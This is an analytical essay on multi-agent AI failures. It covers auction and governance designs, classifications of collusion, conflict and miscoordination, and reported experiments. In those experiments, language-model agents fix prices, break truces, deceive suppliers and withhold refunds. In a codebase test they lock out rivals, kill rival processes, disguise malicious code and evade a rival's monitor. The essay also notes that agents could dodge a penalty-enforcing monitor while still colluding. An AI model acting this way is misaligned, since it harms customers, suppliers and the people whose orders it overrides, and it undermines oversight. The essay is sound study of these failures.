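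Finally, the designer may have a stake in the result. An auctioneer that keeps the revenue could invent a bid of 7.9 for the cluster time and raise the price from 5 to 7.9, and the bidders could not tell from the result. In RLHF, a developer influences the outcome by choosing whose ratings to collect. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that this choice already gives people different weights without anyone stating them. Their methods make the weights explicit but leave open who should set them.

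### Agent markets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose designing markets for AI agents instead of letting them emerge by accident. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where agents trade. Its permeability is how much events inside it and events in the human economy affect each other. Limiting permeability, for example by giving agents a separate currency, could help contain a crisis like the flash crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading is thought to have set off. A completely sealed market would be useless, though, because the agents have to obtain things that people want.

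Tomašev and colleagues suggest sharing resources fairly through auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same budget, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result passes the "envy test" if nobody would rather have what someone else received. However, equal budgets do not make the agents equally capable, and the researchers cite a study in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Strategyproof rules would reduce this advantage. In a second-price auction, for example, a simple agent that bids its user's true value does as well as the cleverest agent could.

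In one scenario from *Virtual Agent Economies*, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for payment. If one of them already holds the booking, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no unsubsidised voluntary scheme can guarantee that the booking goes to the user who values it more. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that efficient schemes can exist when the parties start with equal claims. Equal starting shares can therefore help efficiency as well as fairness. The paper is a proposal, so how well such markets would work with real agents remains to be tested.

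### Institutional AI

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of agents with public rules and penalties instead of relying on each agent's training. A "governance graph" lists the standings an agent can have, such as warned, fined or suspended, and the conditions for moving between them. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, and another called the Controller imposes the listed penalties.

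Under the proposal, the best joint outcome becomes a Nash equilibrium if the penalty for departing from it is larger than the most any agent could gain by departing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a fine of just over 1 is therefore enough if the Oracle detects every defection, but the fine must exceed 4 if it detects only a quarter of them.

Pierucci and colleagues aim to make compliance a dominant strategy, but their inequality shows only that it is an equilibrium. In the mammoth hunt, nobody gains by leaving the good equilibrium, so the inequality holds without any penalty, but both groups may still end up gathering fruit. Making hunting dominant would require a fine of more than 1 for gathering.

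A companion experiment tested the approach in a simulated market. In each run, two language-model agents acted as firms and repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. Earlier research had found that such agents divide the market between them, each specialising in different products, without being told to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a market without intervention, one where the prompt prohibited collusion, and one with a governance graph. They used six combinations of models and 90 runs per condition.

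Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without intervention and in 5.6% of those with the governance graph. The average collusion score on the paper's scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement. This is good evidence that enforced penalties can influence current models more than instructions do, at least in a market with two known firms and public results.

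The experiment is a weaker test of whether the agents would stop looking for ways to collude. The Oracle relied on public market outcomes, and the researchers also used the structure of the market to measure collusion. Agents that learned to avoid the patterns the Oracle could detect would score well even if they found another way to keep prices high. The rules define each violation and penalty in advance, so they are incomplete in the way Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe. Someone has to update them when agents find a form of collusion they do not cover.

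## Naming the failures, and testing the names on AI agents

Anyone who writes penalties for a group of AI agents, or revises the penalties when the agents find a loophole, has to describe the failures the penalties should prevent. A good name for a failure separates cases that look alike, points to a cause and suggests a remedy.

The mammoth hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma show why this matters. Both games can leave the players with a result they dislike, and an observer who saw only the results could not tell the two apart. In the hunt, a message is enough to fix the problem. If one group announces that it will hunt, the other does best to hunt too, and the first group has no reason to lie. In the dilemma, a promise to cooperate does little, because a player who is believed does better by breaking it. The players need a fine, a contract or a long relationship. Someone who called both cases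 "coordination failures" might try to fix the dilemma by giving the players a way to send messages.

### Three classifications

Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a problem that also affects single agents. An agent optimises a metric that only approximates its goal, using a simplified model of the world, and hard optimisation can produce situations where the metric no longer approximates the goal. Other agents make this more likely, because they change the world too and nobody can model them completely. Manheim divides the resulting failures into five kinds.

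- Accidental steering: several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- Coordination failure: agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible.
- Adversarial optimisation: an opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model, as when a trader buys heavily to fool others about where a price is heading.
- Input spoofing and filtering: an opponent supplies false evidence, such as fake reviews, or hides true evidence.
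- Goal co-option: an opponent tampers directly with the victim's reward, data or output.

Toy models illustrate each kind. In one model of accidental steering, each agent i contributes xᵢ. The result is worth a + Σxᵢ if the total contribution is at or below a threshold T, and a − Σxᵢ if it is above. Suppose a is 0, T is 100, and three fishing fleets in separate waters each catch 40. Two fleets would produce a value of 80, but three produce −120, and no fleet sees anything wrong in its own waters. In a model of coordination failure, agents bid for a resource and receive shares in proportion to their bids. If two agents with budgets of 10 both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left to use it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left.

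Manheim attributes all five kinds to models that do not fully account for other agents. This explanation fits many accidents, but two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can predict each other perfectly and still both defect. Under the paper's definition, an agent in a multi-agent failure must also damage its own outcome, so a cartel that succeeds at its customers' expense does not count as a failure.

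Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify situations instead of failures. They use the number of people who delegate a task, followed by the number of AI systems that receive it, to define four types: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. An institution counts as one person if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger argue that single/single cases will rarely stay single/single for long if the system is powerful. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce the system.

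This division helps identify who has to agree to a remedy. One principal can give all its agents the same objective, while several principals need a bargain or a set of rules. But a price war between two companies' agents and a price-fixing cartel between them are both multi/multi, so we can't tell what went wrong from the type alone. Critch and Krueger also allow the same software to be counted as several systems or as one composite system.

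*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents share goals and whether their cooperation is wanted. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. Conflict is a failure to cooperate when goals differ, and it includes any outcome of a mixed-motive game that leaves a Pareto improvement available. Collusion is unwanted cooperation.

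To these three names they add seven risk factors that can lead to any of the failures:

- information asymmetries, when some agents know things that others do not
- network effects, when small changes in the agents or their connections alter the whole group
- selection pressures, when training or market competition favours harmful behaviour
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops
- problems of commitment and trust
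- emergent agency, when a group has goals or abilities that no member has
- weaknesses in security.

A diagnosis can then name both a failure and a factor behind it, as in "conflict caused by private information". Hammond and colleagues say that the factors overlap and the list is incomplete. They also use the names to make a prediction. Miscoordination should tend to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and understanding one another, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing the interests that cause them.

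One of their own tests shows a clear case of miscoordination. Pairs of GPT-3.5 models had to make way for emergency vehicles. Without special training, they failed to make way in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. That pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, although both models were trying to let the vehicle through.

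### Price fixing and the crowded queue

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents based on Claude models interacted. Most of the cases are harder to name than the emergency vehicles. In one experiment, three to eight agents played a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers of the same product each post a price and buyers prefer the cheapest. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

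Suppose there are 30 buyers and three sellers, all charging 16. Each seller makes a profit of 60. A seller that drops its price to 15.99 attracts all 30 buyers and makes nearly 180, so in a single round the sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to 10. In a repeated game, they can keep the price high if each expects undercutting to start a permanent price war. With n sellers, a seller that keeps the high price earns 1/n of the total profit in every round, while one that undercuts earns almost all of it, but only once. High prices are therefore stable if the chance δ of another round is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three sellers and 87.5% for eight.

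When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. The sign of collusion is how far the price stays above the wholesale cost, because competing sellers in a Bertrand game also end up charging identical prices.

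"Collusion" fits the agreements on minimum prices only from the point of view of someone who wants competition; companies that owned such sellers might welcome the agreements. The name therefore depends on the designer's criterion as well as on the game, and a specification has to state whose criterion it uses. Closing the private channel may not be enough to prevent these agreements, because the sellers could still coordinate through the public list. Penalties based on the prices themselves, like those in the governance-graph experiment, can be applied without finding the channel.

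In another experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Manheim's "accidental steering" describes the mechanism well, since a few such programs might do no harm but many together overwhelm the system. Choosing between Hammond and colleagues' names requires knowing the agents' goals. If each agent was trying only to get its own jobs through, this was conflict over a shared resource, because an agent that slowed down alone would lose its place. If they were all trying to get as many jobs as possible through, it was miscoordination. Agents with a shared goal may need only a place to agree on a protocol, but agents with separate goals might agree to slow down and then cheat. Anthropic suggests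 a central forum and adds that its success would depend on the agents' prompts and motivations, and on how readily the model collaborates. A strict limit on each agent's requests would help in both cases, though, so an engineer could fix this queue without choosing a name.

The agreement that would have saved the queue is much like the one that fixed the prices. In both, agents exchange messages, promise to hold back, and keep the promise as long as the others do. Regulators call such an agreement a quota when it protects a fishery and a cartel when it restricts sales. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which 15 language models managed a shared lake, a common pasture or industrial pollution. The most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54% of cases. Training models to do better on that test might also make them better at running a cartel, so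 a single score for "cooperativeness" would be hard to interpret.

### When every agent does the same thing

Agents with the same model, the same tools and similar instructions tend to make the same choices. In Anthropic's version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all chose the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

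This simultaneous defection is conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it, since all the agents could have done better. But calling it conflict does not explain why they defected at the same time. Each agent may have planned to surprise the others, which works only if the others are still cooperating. An agent that recognised how similar the players were would have expected the others to plan the same surprise, and an evidential reasoner would have had a reason to keep cooperating. Hammond and colleagues classify this similarity only as a risk factor, under network effects. Mixing different models might prevent simultaneous defection, but it would not remove the temptation to defect.

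Similar agents can also fail when they have nothing to gain from one another's losses. In an early version of an experiment in which agents built a computer game together, 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a swarm to create impressive projects individually, and over half chose to build a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

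These cases count as miscoordination if the agents shared a goal, and so does the emergency-vehicle test, but the two kinds of failure need opposite remedies. The driving models failed because they followed different conventions, and a single convention would have helped. The programming agents failed because they made the same choice, and they needed a way to choose differently, such as assigned tasks or random numbers. An engineer who knows only that a failure is miscoordination still has to find out whether the agents should make the same choice or different ones.

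In the full game-building experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but completed few of them, because the agents often abandoned proposals that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and got most of its changes accepted. A developer therefore couldn't use the share of accepted changes alone to tell whether agents were working well together or avoiding one another.

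"Miscoordination" fits this experiment well, since every swarm had one task. The name also suggests familiar remedies, and Anthropic tried two of them, assigning roles to teams and appointing one agent as chief executive. Neither made much difference. All the games were poor, partly because the models lacked good taste in games, which better coordination would not fix.

### Three agents and one codebase

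Anthropic's most revealing experiment is the codebase conflict from the earlier discussion of who counts as a player. Three instances of the same model each had a virtual machine and instructions to convert one Python backend, the server-side part of an application, into a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

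All the models tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They locked one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as someone else's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. Either one agent locked out the others (force), all but one gave up (passivity), all three accepted a truce, or the episode remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

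The figure for Mythos 5 makes its agents look more peaceful than they were. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. In a real company, the lockout might already have done its damage by then. Anthropic concludes that the ability to carry out tasks well is separate from the inclination to cooperate, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

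Whether "conflict" is the right name depends on payoffs that the instructions leave open. Suppose an agent gets 1 if the backend ends up in its language and 0 otherwise. As long as one language wins, the payoffs add up to 1, and no agent can gain unless another loses. Hammond and colleagues exclude such games from their definition of conflict because there is no mutual gain for the agents to miss. If the fighting leaves the server unusable, however, everyone gets 0 and any settlement is a Pareto improvement. The endless fights then count as conflict, but an episode in which one agent immediately locks out the other two does not, though the employer would probably object to that as well.

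The name also leaves out what the agents believed. Their colleagues had received contradictory orders, so the agents could have asked a person which order to follow. Instead they acted as though they faced saboteurs, whom an agent has some reason to lock out and little reason to talk to. They were playing a different game from the one the experimenters had set up. Like the players in the example from Ferguson and colleagues, they could respond sensibly to their own model of the game and still do great damage. Many of the agents that reached a truce did so after recognising that the others were following orders. They removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to intervene.

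The risk factor "information asymmetries" is therefore at least as useful here as the name "conflict". Critch and Krueger's types also raise the question of whether one confused employer or three separate ones had given the orders, which the agents did not know. One employer could choose a language, but three would need some way to settle the dispute, and an agent that gave way might be failing the person it worked for.

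In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents invented such a procedure by holding a contest to see which language gave the best performance. One Rust agent proposed a measurable standard that all three would accept, after working out that Rust would probably win. In its reasoning, it described the idea as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and elsewhere reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up control of the code.

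The contest was much better than sabotage, and a performance test is a reasonable way to choose a language. But the agent that proposed the rule had a stake in the result, like a principal who argues for the bargaining solution that suits it. The contest resolved a conflict if the users wanted their agents to settle the matter among themselves, but if the users wanted to decide, the losing agents abandoned their instructions because of a private agreement, which comes close to collusion.

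Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model considers how others see the situation and whether it stops and defers to a person when it should. Researchers could help separate misunderstanding from incentives with a further experiment in which they tell the agents from the start that the others have received conflicting orders. If the sabotage disappeared, misunderstanding would explain most of it. If it continued, the incentive to finish the task would be the more likely cause.

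Escalation also happens outside programming. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight simulated countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Those models are old, but Anthropic's results suggest newer ones can still escalate before they look for a settlement.

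### Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, is longer and more open-ended. Several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year, buying from suppliers and dealing with customers. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), each model's task was to make more money than the others. An agent that took this literally would gain nothing from an agreement that raised everyone's profits equally, but it could gain a lot from making an agreement and breaking it.

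GPT-5.6 Sol did that in a game against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14. If customers always choose the cheapest machine, three machines charging $2.15 would each earn about 22 cents for every bottle sold at the location, while a machine that undercut the other two by a cent would earn 64 cents.

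Sol's proposal was an attempt at collusion. Its betrayal was a failure to cooperate, but in a market, regulators want cartels to fail. Customers benefited by only a cent. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts do not rank the models by safety, because breaking a price agreement can help customers, while an agent with the same habit would be a bad partner in the crowded queue. Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements.

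Results have varied widely between models. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models, and also earned less. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an interview with the co-founder of Andon Labs, reported that GPT-5.5 had been "basically clean" and had won its round by charging less. The rules therefore don't make collusion unavoidable, and colluding isn't always the best way to win.

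In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported four Arena games without collusion. GPT-6 Sol won three of them and finished with an average of $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. However, all three models deceived suppliers, either in the Arena or in solo runs. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

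None of Hammond and colleagues' three main names for failures describes this behaviour well. The agents did not cooperate against the suppliers, so a monitor that checked only for collusion would have flagged none of the three models. A supplier can also lose money to a cheat without missing any mutual gain. Hammond and colleagues list deception under information asymmetries, and Manheim's "input spoofing" fits the false price histories particularly well.

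The same applies to refunds. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six Arena runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won, according to TechRepublic. Refusing a deserved refund is wrong whether or not a competitor is present, so a lone agent could do it just as easily. Competition may still make such refusals more likely. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare the same model's behaviour with and without rivals.

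Four or six games are too few for firm conclusions about any model, and the opponents change from round to round. If a model stops colluding, it may have become more honest, or it may have had no opponent in that round willing to join a cartel. Playing each new model against the same set of opponents would help distinguish these explanations.

### Are the names too tidy?

Each of these diagnoses assumes that someone can identify the players and what they want. Stone raised a similar worry in replying to Shoham and colleagues, that a problem may formally be a game even if treating it as one doesn't help to solve it. The codebase experiment supports this objection, because two reasonable guesses about the payoffs put it in different categories, and even the number of employers was unclear. The Hugging Face incident is harder still, because investigators can count the players in several ways.

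Those who devised the classifications accept part of this objection. Manheim says the toy models are deliberately simplified and that a version in game-theoretic notation would need more complicated specifications. Hammond and colleagues note that some failures come from incompetence or weak security, in which case the agents' goals may hardly matter. They also call it contentious to describe agents as "selecting" an equilibrium, and say their discussion does not depend on doing so.

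Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, classify systems by who can govern the agents, which avoids guessing at payoffs. In the first tier, one organisation controls all the agents. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, and in the third, agents meet on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. They also stress that words such as "colluding" describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying humanlike intent.

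An organisation can usually work out its tier before it deploys its agents, but it may never learn exactly what they want. The tier also limits the available remedies. If one company controls all three agents in the codebase, it can withdraw two of the orders, but on the open internet there may be nobody with that authority. However, two failures in the same tier can need opposite remedies. One company might have agents that flood its queue because they do not communicate, and others that are supposed to check one another's work but secretly agree to approve everything. More private communication would help with the first problem and make the second worse.

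The main reply to the objection is that engineers have to choose a remedy even when the game is unclear, and a remedy for one kind of failure can cause another. The table gives four examples.

| Change | Problem it can reduce | Problem it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| Give agents a private channel | Duplicate work and crowded queues | Price fixing |
| Train agents to follow other agents' instructions | Clashes within a team | Collusion in harmful projects |
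| Train agents to resist manipulation | Exploitation by rivals | Threats, lies and refusal to compromise |
| Make agents more sceptical of what others report | Deception | Ignoring the one agent that knows better |

The second and third examples come from decisions about training. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that, in OpenAI's view, an important reason why the agents deferred to one another was that they had been trained as subordinates to an orchestrator. It also reports that Anthropic traced Claude's lies, threats and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. Training meant to protect Claude from exploitation therefore seems to have made it more exploitative. According to the foundation, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs, which ran the test, still found some cartels,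 so it is safer to conclude that the change reduced the behaviour.

Anthropic tested both sides of the last example in the table. In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable, so it could find the liar only by noticing contradictions between reports. As that rate increased, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

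The other experiment gave four agents different facts about a choice between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent held pointed to the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups mostly failed because members did not mention what only they knew, or did not insist on it once the others seemed to agree.

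Making every agent more trusting would improve performance on the second task and worsen it on the first, and making every agent more suspicious would do the opposite. Mythos 5 did best on both, so a model that judges better whom to believe can avoid much of the trade-off. The same may be true of other pairs in the table. An agent that can tell a shared queue from a market could hold back in the queue and compete in the market, but its developer would have to specify which situations count as each.

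The names are most useful when they lead to a test. Calling the crowded queue a conflict implies that agents would slow down if their reward depended on the total number of jobs accepted. Calling it miscoordination implies that letting them agree on a protocol would be enough, even with the rewards unchanged. Researchers can try each change separately to see which works. An engineer has little reason to prefer a name that implies no such difference over a plain description of what the agents did.
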